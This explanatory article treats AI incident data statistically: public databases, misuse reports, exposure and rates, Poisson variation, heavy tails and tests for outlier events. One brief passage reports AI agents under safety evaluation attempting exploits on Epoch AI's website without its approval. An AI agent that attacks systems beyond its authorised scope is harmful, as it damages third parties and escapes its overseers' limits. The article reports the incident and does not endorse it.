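# Distinguishing a new risk regime from an extreme draw in AI incident data

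## What AI incident data record

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure caused harm or nearly did. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a court filing full of invented citations, and a scam call in a cloned voice. Public collections of these events follow the example of aviation and computer security, where shared records of failures help engineers prevent new ones. Regulators, researchers and insurers also use them, mostly to spot new dangers and judge whether old ones are growing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of "AI incident" as of July 2025, and uses a working definition that includes near misses as well as actual harm.

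When incident records get worse, it is hard to tell why. Suppose a company uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, to handle its invoices. The agents cause four incidents in a normal year, but this year they caused eight, and one of those cost $400,000, more than any before it. The agents may have become more dangerous, but the company may also have given them twice as much work, begun to log mistakes that its staff used to fix quietly, or simply had a bad year. The world's incident data is even harder to interpret, because outsiders seldom know how much work the systems did or how many mistakes went unlogged. It therefore matters a good deal how events get into the data.

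### Public databases

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020 and is now a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or company notice, and a human editor decides what to do with it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions. Is there a specific event? Can an AI system be identified? Did that system help cause the harm, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it? Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Does at least one source support the essentials?

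In the database, an event counts as a "near harm" only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors record a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually record nothing if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database therefore contains few records of built-in safeguards working.

Editors also distinguish reports from incidents. A report is one source document, so ten articles about a crash are ten reports of a single incident, and a later lawsuit over the crash does not add another incident. Heavy coverage of one event therefore does not inflate the incident count, although coverage still determines which events anyone notices. Each incident adds one to the total, however much harm it caused. In mid-November 2026, the front page of the AI Incident Database listed a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing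 software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million. It also listed a self-driving bus that had struck a stone wall in Japan and hurt nobody.

The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how the monitor uses software to classify events in the news. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The models classify a summary of the event first and then its individual articles, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. Finally, the software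 compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges those that match.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to group news articles into events, which is fast and multilingual but has its own problems. The software attaches articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a story that returns to the news can count twice. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since. The hazard category is very broad. Entries for 2 December 2026 include Elon Musk's warning that AI could drive humanity extinct and a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks on banks. The AI Incident Database's editors would normally reject both, since they exclude forecasts and general warnings. The monitor's running total, about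 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, therefore partly counts statements about AI risk.

Both collections depend heavily on published reporting, so they miss most of what journalists miss. Atherton and McGregor expect their own database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language stories, and to underrepresent harms inside private organisations or in routine administration. Even a published story may never reach the databases' editors. The records themselves also have gaps. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. For example, a victim of a deepfake scam knows which platform carried the advertisement but rarely knows which tool produced it.

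### Misuse reports and red-team findings

AI developers see misuse that never makes the news. A misuse report is a developer's account of people it caught using its systems to do harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains on its *Threat Intelligence* page how a case arises. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators review the user's activity, try to identify the user, and ban the accounts. Some of these cases are then made public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm that include cyber operations, surveillance and fraud.

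Such reports can describe an attack from the attacker's side, including attempts that failed. They leave out anything the developer did not detect or chose not to publish, and everything that happened on other companies' models. Misuse of models that people download and run on their own computers is especially likely to be missed, because no developer monitors it. The reports also come out at irregular intervals. Anthropic's earlier ones appeared in March, August and November 2025, and the latest followed ten months later. A longer list of cases may reflect more misuse, better detection or a longer gap between reports.

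A red-team finding is a harmful behaviour or weakness that people discover by deliberately testing an AI system. The testers set up a situation that might provoke the behaviour, run the model through it, often many times, and record what it does. Outsiders can use the finding as data only when someone publishes it, which happens unevenly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that the leading developers test their models this way but rarely disclose results on benchmarks that outsiders could compare. Of the seven prominent models it examined, only Claude Opus 4.5 had reported results on more than two of the safety and responsibility benchmarks.

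Red-team findings can't establish how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. If a model misbehaves in 5 of 100 tests designed to tempt it, ordinary users may encounter such situations daily or never. But the testers know how many tests they ran, while news-based databases have no comparable count of the occasions when an incident could have occurred.

The AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that stay inside testing, as well as demonstrations of security weaknesses that no one has exploited. A test that reaches a real target can still be recorded, as Incident 1828 was. In late October 2026, Trajectory Labs was running safety evaluations of publicly available models when its AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI had not approved the first of these episodes or received notice of it.

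### The yearly counts

The headline figures come from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database. The index lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly count was under 100 before 2022. The OECD monitor records far more incidents, with 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database's total for all of 2025.

The AI Incident Database's current counts for 2024 and 2025 may differ from those in the AI Index, which prints a snapshot of a database that keeps changing. The database's editors file each incident under the date of the event where they can establish one, and they keep finding old events. Between May and July 2026, for example, they added an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, which raised the total for 2021. They can also merge or remove records. Copies of the series go out of date in the same way, as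 Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns about its own chart, which takes its numbers from the AI Index of April 2025.

For 2026, the simplest guide is the database's numbering, since each new incident gets the next number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) gives the range for August to October 2025, and three later roundups do the same for the quarters ending in January, April and July 2026. The last row below ends at the highest number on the front page in mid-November.

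| When editors added the records | Incident numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

That makes 467 new numbers since the start of February, or about 500 for 2026 to mid-November if January accounted for a third of its batch. The 500 can't be compared with the 233 and 362 to show a trend, because those two figures count events by the year they happened, while the 500 counts records by the year editors created them. Many of those records concern earlier years, since Atherton and the other editors work through old material in batches.

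A single total also combines types of harm whose report counts move in different directions. Booth describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by type of harm. In its classifications, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. The tool's makers have not yet fully validated these classifications.

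### Exposure, rate and severity

Suppose the company's invoice agents handle one million invoices in a normal year. That is the exposure, the amount of AI use in which an incident could have happened. The rate is incidents divided by exposure, here four per million invoices. Public databases provide incident counts but not exposure, so Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

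Severity is the size of the harm, in this case dollars lost. The severity distribution gives the probability that an incident's loss will reach each size. Suppose long experience with similar agents shows that 90 incidents in 100 cost less than $10,000, nine cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and one costs more. The rare, very large losses make up the tail of the distribution. With four incidents in a year, the chance that at least one costs more than $100,000 is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. With eight, it is about 8%. A year with more incidents is more likely to include a very large loss, even if the agents are no worse than before.

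Counts also vary by luck. The standard model for this is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently of one another and at a constant rate. If the expected count is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k events is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For the company λ is 4, the rate times the exposure. The probability of exactly eight incidents is 4⁸ × e⁻⁴ / 8!, which comes to 65,536 × 0.0183 / 40,320, or about 3%. Adding the probabilities of nine, ten and so on gives about 5% for eight or more. So a company whose agents never change should expect a year this bad about once in twenty.

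The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. It is 2 for an expected count of 4, or half the mean, and 20 for an expected count of 400, or a twentieth of the mean. If AI incidents follow a Poisson distribution, large counts should therefore vary much less, relative to their mean, than small ones. But incidents may well not follow this distribution, because one flaw in a widely used AI model can cause dozens of them in a week, and one criminal group can run a long series of scams. This clustering makes very high counts more likely than the Poisson formula suggests.

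### Four explanations of a surge

The company's bad year may have been an extreme draw, a rare and severe outcome of a process that has not changed. If so, it was by chance that the company had eight incidents instead of the expected four and that one of them was unusually severe, and next year will probably look normal again.

Alternatively, exposure may have grown. If the agents handled two million invoices this year and the risk per invoice did not change, the expected count is 8, and the probability of eight or more incidents is about 55%. The company still loses more money in this case.

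More complete reporting would produce the same figures without any extra harm. The agents may always have caused about eight incidents a year, with staff logging only half of them in the past. In public data, ascertainment (how events are noticed, classified and recorded) depends on reporters and editors as much as on AI. Atherton told Booth that the rise in the AI Incident Database partly reflects greater media scrutiny. The OECD notes on its monitor's front page that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, despite the attention they get.

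The remaining explanation is a regime shift. A risk regime is a period in which the process behind the incidents keeps the same rate, severity distribution and dependence between events. A regime shift is a lasting change in at least one of these. The company may have installed a new model that errs twice as often. It may have let the agents make payments without approval, which could make each error far more expensive without changing the number of errors. Or it may have put every agent on the same software, so that one bug now affects all of them on the same day.

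These explanations can also combine. If the company's use of the agents grew by half and the share of incidents that staff logged rose from 60% to 80%, the expected number of logged incidents would double from four to eight, even though the risk per invoice had not changed.

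## What a new risk regime is, and what it is not

The number of incidents that reach a database in a given period is, on average, the product of three quantities:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × rate × probability of being recorded

The rate here is the true number of incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone records them. Suppose the invoice company's agents handle one million invoices a year and cause five incidents per million, and staff log 80% of them. The company should then expect 1 × 5 × 0.8 = 4 logged incidents a year. If either the exposure or the rate doubles, it should expect eight. Logging every incident would raise the original figure only to five. A company that already catches most of its incidents can therefore rule out better logging as the main cause of a doubling. Nobody can do that for the public databases, which miss an unknown and probably large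 share of incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both warn that raw counts mix exposure, the incident rate and the share of incidents recorded.

A risk regime lasts only as long as the rate, the severity distribution (F) and the dependence between events all stay the same. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) similarly defines a regime as a period with its own values for some or all of the parameters that govern the data. Exposure and the probability that an event is recorded are not part of the definition of a risk regime, so growth in either is not a regime shift.

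The severities in a database are not a fair sample of F. The company's staff will notice a $100,000 loss but may overlook half of the $500 ones. If they start to log losses more carefully, the average recorded loss will fall even though F has not changed.

### How a regime can shift

For simplicity, suppose from here on that staff log every incident and that the true average is four a year. A new model that errs twice as often would raise the average to eight.

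A change in F can leave the number of incidents unchanged. If the company lets its agents make payments without approval, the share of incidents that cost more than $100,000 might rise from 1% to 10%. The company would still have about four incidents a year, but it should expect a loss of that size every two and a half years instead of every 25.

A change in the dependence between incidents is the easiest change to miss. Suppose the company moves all its agents to the same software, and a fault now occurs once a year on average and causes four incidents. The average is still four incidents a year, but the probability of eight or more in a year rises from 5% to 26%, and the probability of none rises from 2% to 37%. In more than a third of years, managers would see no incidents and might conclude that the agents had become safer.

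A regime can also shift for the better while total harm grows. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that people in the US sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. The share fell in steps as OpenAI changed its models, from an estimated 60% until July 2025 to 20% in August and September and 8% for the rest of the year. The researchers applied OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every other chatbot, which may not have improved as much. Allowing for such errors, they give a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10%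 probability that both rose.

A regulator who cares about the number of people harmed has reason to act in a case like this, whether or not the risk regime has shifted. But the remedy may depend on the cause. Limits on deployment or access may work best if harm rose because use grew, but if the rate of harm per use rose, the system itself needs work.

The choice of exposure unit can make a shift appear or hide a real one. If each of the company's customers sends twice as many invoices, incidents per customer double while incidents per invoice stay the same. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes the same problem in research on war. Some scholars divide the number of wars by the number of pairs of countries that could fight. If the number of countries grows from 50 to 200, the number of pairs grows from 1,225 to 19,900, so this rate would fall steeply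 even if the number of wars per year stayed the same. The unit should be whatever creates the opportunity for harm, which for the company is an invoice.

### Trends, cycles, clusters and alternating states

A gradual trend has no single date of change. Suppose incidents per quarter rise steadily: 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24. An analyst who cuts the series in half will find averages of 13 and 21, and may report a 62% jump in the middle, although the count rose by two there, as it did every quarter. Assuming a jump, the analyst would forecast 21 incidents for the next quarter, but if the trend continues there will be 26.

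A trend can still cause a shift. Ecologists use "regime shift" for an abrupt, long-term change in an ecosystem, and *A spatial regime shift from predator to prey dominance* explains that gradually changing conditions can trigger one by crossing a threshold. Similarly, the cost of cloning a voice might fall smoothly for years, and scam calls might multiply once a call costs less than it earns on average. Many ecologists also require a shift to be hard to reverse, according to *Disentangling conditional effects of multiple regime shifts on Atlantic cod productivity*. That would be a poor rule for AI, since a developer can often withdraw a bad model within hours. A better test is whether the change would last without intervention.

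In a cycle, the rate comes back down by itself, but people can easily mistake a long cycle for a permanent change, as the record of Atlantic hurricanes shows. Observers recorded about three times as many major hurricanes a year in recent decades as in the mid-nineteenth century. *Changes in Atlantic major hurricane frequency since the late-19th century* (Vecchi, Landsea and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many storms earlier observers had missed by comparing the tracks of satellite-era storms with the historical positions of ships. Adding the missing storms removed most of the long-term rise. The increase since the 1970s was a recovery from an unusually quiet period, so someone whose data began in 1970 could have mistaken that recovery for a new regime. The long-term trend is still disputed. *Atlantic tropical cyclones downscaled from climate reanalyses show increasing activity* (Emanuel,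 2021) simulated storms from historical sea temperatures and air pressure, and found the same undercount and lull, but also a real long-term increase.

A temporary cluster ends when its cause does. If a flaw in one model makes thirty chatbots give dangerous advice until the developer fixes it a week later, the long-run process may not have changed. But clusters can also form through contagion, where one incident leads to another, as when criminals copy a scam that worked. These clusters may continue after the original cause has gone. Mohler (2013), in *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data*, simulated both kinds and found them hard to tell apart by eye. His statistical model distinguished them better, but in simulations without contagion it still attributed up to a sixth of the events in busy periods to contagion.

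A shift is hardest to distinguish from a process that has always moved between calm and violent states. *What's Real About the Business Cycle?* (Hamilton, 2005) models US unemployment from 1948 to 2004 as such a process, with monthly probabilities of moving between three states (normal growth, mild recession and severe recession). The economy spends about 81% of its time in normal growth, usually for around three years at a stretch. Economists call each state a regime, but the probabilities of switching are fixed, so a new recession does not mean that the underlying process has changed.

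Whether a change counts as "lasting" depends on the time span considered. A violent state with a 1% chance of ending each month lasts 100 months on average. A company that plans a year ahead should treat the start of such a state as a regime shift, but a historian studying a period of two centuries would not.

Abraham and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They describe the risk from driverless cars as rising and falling repeatedly, and the risk from deepfakes as having shifted irreversibly. However, they chose their methods because the two series seemed to behave that way. They used a model of recurring states for the cars and a method for detecting breaks for the deepfakes, so their results can't independently confirm the difference.

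### What a short series cannot settle

In a short series, an alternating process may switch only once, and a single switch looks exactly like a permanent shift. Even with more data, the two may be hard to tell apart for a long time. In *Long Memory and Structural Change*, Diebold and Inoue (1999) studied a related confusion, between regime switching and long memory. A series has long memory if a high value keeps raising later values for a very long time. The correlation between observations k periods apart shrinks roughly in proportion to k²ᵈ⁻¹, where d is between 0 and ½, which is much slower than in a short-memory series.

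Diebold and Inoue simulated 10,000 series at each of many settings, using a process that switched between two averages and had only short memory. They then ran a standard test for long memory, which should give a false positive about 5% of the time. When the process had a 99% chance of staying in its current state each period, the test falsely found long memory in 38% of series with 100 observations and 91% of series with 500. Some of the 38% reflects the test's weakness on short series, since it was wrong about 17% of the time in a similar simulation with almost no changes in the average. But the rise to 91% comes from the switching. As a series gets longer, its persistence becomes easy to detect well before there are enough switches to show that switching is the source.

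When the chance of staying in the same regime was 95%, which made switches more frequent, the error rate peaked at 49% with 400 observations and fell to 19% with 3,500. Collecting 3,500 monthly observations would take almost 300 years, and the AI Incident Database has existed for fewer than 90 months.

The opposite error, finding a break where there is none, is also easy to make. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a paper on electricity demand, proves this for a common method of counting breaks that assumes short memory. If a series has long memory and no breaks, the probability that the method finds at least one approaches 1 as the series grows. *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* (2006) proposes a test to distinguish long memory from breaks. Shi, in *Can we distinguish regime switching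 from long memory?*, starts from evidence that analysts can avoid the confusion if they control for its cause. However, Shi works with financial series, which are far longer than any available for AI incidents.

Very severe events are rare, which makes it harder to tell a regime change from chance. Ten large interstate wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, began between 1914 and 1939, and only five began in the next 64 years. Many scholars see this as a regime shift. Clauset tested the idea by simulating histories that kept the dates of all 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 but drew their sizes at random from the historical ones, so the distribution of sizes never changed. Even so, 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940, and 11% contained one at least as violent as the one from 1914 to 1939. The post-war pattern would have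 to continue for about another 100 years to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Other researchers find a change but disagree about when it happened. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists 1950 and 1965 as the leading candidates, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other possibilities. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) finds 1950 the most likely date, but 1939 and 1965 remain plausible. Clauset claims only that a dramatic change would be clearer in the data, not that nothing changed.

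It also takes a long record to tell whether events follow a cycle. Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones*, needed 6,000 years of lake sediment to find that the timing of large Himalayan earthquakes is close to random, with some clustering. Seismologists usually model these earthquakes as roughly periodic.

### Four hard cases

An event can be the first of its kind even when the underlying risk has not changed. Suppose 50 kinds of freak accident are possible, and each happens at a constant average rate of once in 50 years. About one accident will happen in a typical year, and in the early years nearly every one will be the first of its kind. A first event indicates a shift in risk only if the rate of such events used to be zero or much lower. Sometimes the mechanism shows that it was zero. For example, nobody could have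 cloned a voice for a scam call before the software existed. If everything the event required had been in place for years, it may just have been rare.

**A danger that has risen but has not yet caused harm** is a regime shift, because the rate and F describe what to expect rather than what has happened. When the company lets agents pay without approval, the expected number of losses over $100,000 rises from 0.04 to 0.4 a year. The probability of getting through the first year without one is still e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the incident log will probably look normal. Abraham and colleagues call the stage before any recorded harm "No Evidenced Occurrence", to stress that a lack of evidence does not mean there is no danger. At this stage the evidence has to come from near misses, deliberate tests, or knowing that the company removed the approval step.

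Suppose one faulty component causes ten incidents in a year when four were expected. The Poisson formula gives a probability of 0.8% for ten or more incidents, but it assumes that incidents occur independently, and these ten share a cause. If a fault like this appears once in ten years on average, the chance of one in any given year is about 10%, so the year was less unusual than the 0.8% figure suggests. All ten incidents count when measuring harm, but they count as one event when estimating how often things go wrong.

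Whether the regime has shifted depends on when the agents began sharing the component. If they always shared it, the process could always produce such clusters. If the company only recently installed it in every agent, the dependence between their failures changed on the day of installation, before any fault appeared.

It can be hard to tell how many events a single entry in a public database represents. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. Using their software, they estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all from two entries.

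**A shift can prompt new safeguards that hide it in the yearly total.** Suppose the company normally has one incident a quarter. In the second quarter a new model triples the rate, and managers then add checks that cut it to half its original level for the rest of the year. The expected total is 1 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5, which nobody could distinguish from the usual four. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which compares one period with the next, misses a spike that reverses within a period.

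With the checks in place, the rate is lower than ever. Without them, or if they failed, it would be three times what it used to be. To measure this second rate, the company must count what the checks block, and the AI Incident Database usually leaves out such cases.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the four explanations of a surge. Each column assumes that only one of them is at work.

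| Observation | Extreme draw | More exposure | More complete recording | Regime shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded count | High for one period, then near the old average | Rises in step with use | Rises, often after a new reporting rule or heavy publicity | Rises if the rate rose; may stay the same if only severity or dependence changed |
| Incidents per unit of exposure | High for one period | Unchanged | Appears to rise, but the true rate is unchanged | Stays higher if the rate rose |
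| Severity mix | One or a few very severe incidents, the rest as before | Unchanged, though the largest loss tends to grow | More minor incidents, since people already noticed the severe ones | Changes throughout if F changed |
| New types of event | An occasional rare type | More rare types, because there are more chances for them | Types that existed before but went unrecorded | Types that depend on a new capability or use |
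| Independent data sources, such as insurance claims | The same bad period, then recovery | Rise in step with use | No rise | A lasting change |
| After publicity fades | Falls back | Stays high while use does | Falls if publicity drove it; stays high if a new rule did | Stays high |

No single row of the table distinguishes all four explanations. A count that stays high after the publicity ends makes an extreme draw unlikely, but heavier use, a new reporting rule or a regime shift could each explain it. Sources that don't depend on the same news coverage are especially useful for testing whether a change in recording explains the rise. Vecchi and colleagues could partly check this for hurricanes, because people on the US coast were much more likely to notice one than ships scattered across the Atlantic were. The number of major hurricanes striking the United States showed no clear long-term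 rise, while the recorded total for the whole Atlantic tripled.

### Is a regime only a modelling choice?

Some economists doubt that regimes exist outside the models. On this view, which Hamilton describes but rejects, a recession is just a run of unusually bad shocks, and dividing history into recessions and expansions is "essentially arbitrary". Watson (2005), in *Commentary*, illustrates the point with a class exercise. He shows students a chart of US output next to charts of three unnamed economies, each with its own booms and recessions, and asks them to identify the countries. He then reveals that he generated all three at random from one unchanging process.

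Regimes matter when they change forecasts. In Hamilton's unemployment model, a 6% unemployment rate would be expected to fall by about 0.6 percentage points over a year of normal growth. If a severe recession began and lasted the whole year, the rate would reach nearly 12%. Watson tested whether knowing the regime improved predictions of output, employment and similar series. It helped a little but seldom beat a simpler model that used the unemployment rate directly, and his verdict on regime models in general was "a cautious maybe".

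The invoice company can apply the same test. After its year of eight incidents, it should expect four next year if it was unlucky and eight if the agents have become twice as error-prone. The probability of eight or more incidents next year is 5% in the first case and 55% in the second, so next year's count will help distinguish the two. If two descriptions give the same forecasts, there is little point in arguing over which is true. Diebold and Inoue reach this conclusion about long memory and rare switching, which they call "different labels for the same phenomenon", and *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022), a later review, repeats the point.

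Forecasts are most of the test, but the cause of an increase also matters to someone who wants to change the outcome. The company would expect eight incidents with either twice as many invoices or twice as many errors per invoice, but going back to the old model would help only if the error rate had doubled.

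## What a single extreme event can show

The invoice company's bad year included a loss of $400,000, more than any before it. Its managers might reason that nothing this bad has happened before, so the risk must have changed. The same argument comes up whenever an AI incident breaks a record. It depends on four premises:

- The old regime made an event this severe very unlikely.
- Someone knows the tail of the old severity distribution well enough to say so.
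- Nobody singled the event out afterwards because it was so extreme.
- A regime shift would have made the event much likelier.

### Heavy tails

In a normal regime, the company expects a loss of more than $100,000 about once in 25 years. The frequency of a $400,000 loss is harder to estimate, because it depends on how fast the probability falls as losses grow beyond the largest it has seen.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a general form for the answer. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, state the central result. Choose a threshold u and keep only the events that exceed it. If u is high enough, the amounts by which they exceed it follow roughly the same family of curves for a broad range of distributions, whatever the smaller events look like. This family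 is the generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that an event above u exceeds it by more than y is

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, events have a maximum size. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail, in which very large events are extremely rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. The simplest heavy tail is the Pareto tail, where σ = ξu and the probability that an event above u exceeds some larger size x is (u/x)ᵃ. The tail index a equals 1/ξ, and a lower index means a heavier tail.

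| Chance that an event above the threshold exceeds | Pareto tail, index 1 | Pareto tail, index 2 | Exponential tail, mean excess equal to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| twice the threshold | 50% | 25% | 37% |
| four times the threshold | 25% | 6% | 5% |
| ten times the threshold | 10% | 1% | about 0.01% |

The last two columns have the same mean excess and nearly agree at four times the threshold, but they differ by a factor of about 80 at ten times the threshold. Data from the middle of the range therefore can't show which tail applies further out.

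The company's $400,000 loss was four times its $100,000 threshold. The chance of a loss that large in any year was about 1% if the tail index was 1, and about 0.2% if the tail was exponential. The company's figures suggest an index near 1, since a tenth as many incidents exceed $100,000 as exceed $10,000.

The index is uncertain. The usual estimate is the number of events above the threshold divided by the sum of ln(x/u) over those events, and its standard error is roughly a/√n. With 20 large losses and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 2.16. The share of losses above the threshold that would exceed ten times the threshold is 14% at the low end of that interval and 0.7% at the high end. This twentyfold range assumes a Pareto tail, and even larger datasets may not settle whether that assumption is right. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) fitted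 two curves to the sizes of large data breaches and could not establish statistically which was better. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) put the index for breaches below 1, which would make the mean infinite if breaches had no maximum size.

AI incident data are even scarcer. Red-teamers can run a model thousands of times to estimate how often it does something rare, but nobody can rerun the last five years of AI use. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds too few AI catastrophes on record to estimate directly how likely extreme losses are to occur together, and proposes using figures from events such as cloud outages. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) takes a known distribution from a similar non-AI system and adds a small probability of a loss from a generalized Pareto tail.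 Experts can set both that probability and the tail's shape parameter, ξ, by judgement. An event that looks impossible under such a tail may therefore only show that the experts chose badly, though the method may still be sensible for pricing insurance.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see "signs of thickening tails". They contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with wrongful-death suits in 2025. However, the record for the most severe incident can only stay the same or rise, so it would be broken from time to time even if the risk stayed constant. Their stronger argument is that agents' capabilities have grown faster than their reliability, which would let mistakes do more damage.

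### Was 11 September 2001 an outlier?

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were too deadly to have plausibly come from the same process as other terrorist attacks. Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people by the count they used, and the next-deadliest killed about 500. They removed the New York attack, fitted a tail distribution to the death tolls of the other large attacks, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that deadly over the 40 years. To account for chance variation in the historical record, they repeated this on 10,000 random resamples of the data and averaged the results.

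Their simpler calculation uses a tail index of about 1.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. (They report 2.4 because their convention adds one.) Such an attack therefore had a (10/2,749)^1.4 chance, or about 1 in 2,600, of killing 2,749 or more. There were 994 such attacks, so the expected number with at least 2,749 deaths was 0.38, and the probability of at least one was 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

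Clauset and Woodard's full method gave a probability of 30% with the threshold fixed at ten deaths, and 35% when they also estimated the threshold. Two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, fitted the data about equally well and gave 19% and 11%. They would have called the attack statistically unlikely only at a probability below about 1%, so they concluded that it was not an outlier. Using only attacks before 1998, they got 48%, although those were mainly international attacks, whose death tolls tend to have a heavier tail.

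The journal printed six replies. Paddock (2013), in the journal's *Editorial*, listed disputed assumptions, including that attacks are independent and that they all come from one distribution. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, pointed out that the database classes the weapon used on 11 September as "other", and that Clauset and Woodard's estimate for this class was only about 6%. Bombs had the highest estimate, 37%, but the curve did not fit the deadliest bombings well. When Mohler gave the 43 deadliest bombings a separate tail, the estimate for bombs fell to about 4%.

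Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in another *Discussion* of the study, tested its error margins on simulated data. In two of their six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. The 11–35% range is therefore less reliable than it looks, though even Mohler's lower estimates are at least 1%.

The study's data do show a large change in the frequency of terrorist attacks. The database records 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, with much of the rise due to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. A change in frequency alone changes the odds of a catastrophe. With the same severity tail, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4–12% chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September within ten years if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and 64–94% if there were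 10,000.

### Dragon kings

Some events may be too large for even a heavy-tailed distribution to explain. Didier Sornette, who studies extreme risks, called them "dragon kings" in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). "King" refers to their size and "dragon" to their unusual origin. He suggests that some mechanism amplifies these events but not others. For example, a fall in share prices may cause panic selling, which lowers prices further. Li, Sornette and colleagues report in *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) that extreme stock-market falls have been 10 to 100 times as frequent as the distribution of the other falls would predict.

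Pisarenko and Sornette (2011), in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*, devised a test that works without knowing the tail index:

1. Take the logarithm of each event's size and sort the events from largest to smallest.
2. Find the gap between each event and the next one down. For the smallest event, use the gap to the threshold.
3. Multiply each gap by the event's rank. If every event comes from the same Pareto tail, these weighted gaps all have the same expected value.
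4. Divide the top gap by the average of the other weighted gaps to get T.

With n events and one suspect, the probability of a T at least this large by chance is

p = (1 + T/(n − 1))^(−(n − 1))

Pisarenko and Sornette treat a p below 0.10 as evidence of a dragon king.

Suppose the company has had five losses above $10,000: $400,000, $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $15,000. The weighted gaps are 2.30, 0.58, 1.22, 1.15 and 2.03. T is 2.30/1.24, or 1.85, and p is 0.22. So although the largest loss is ten times the next, a single heavy tail could easily have produced all five. For p to fall to 0.10, the largest loss would have to be about 48 times the next, or $1.9 million.

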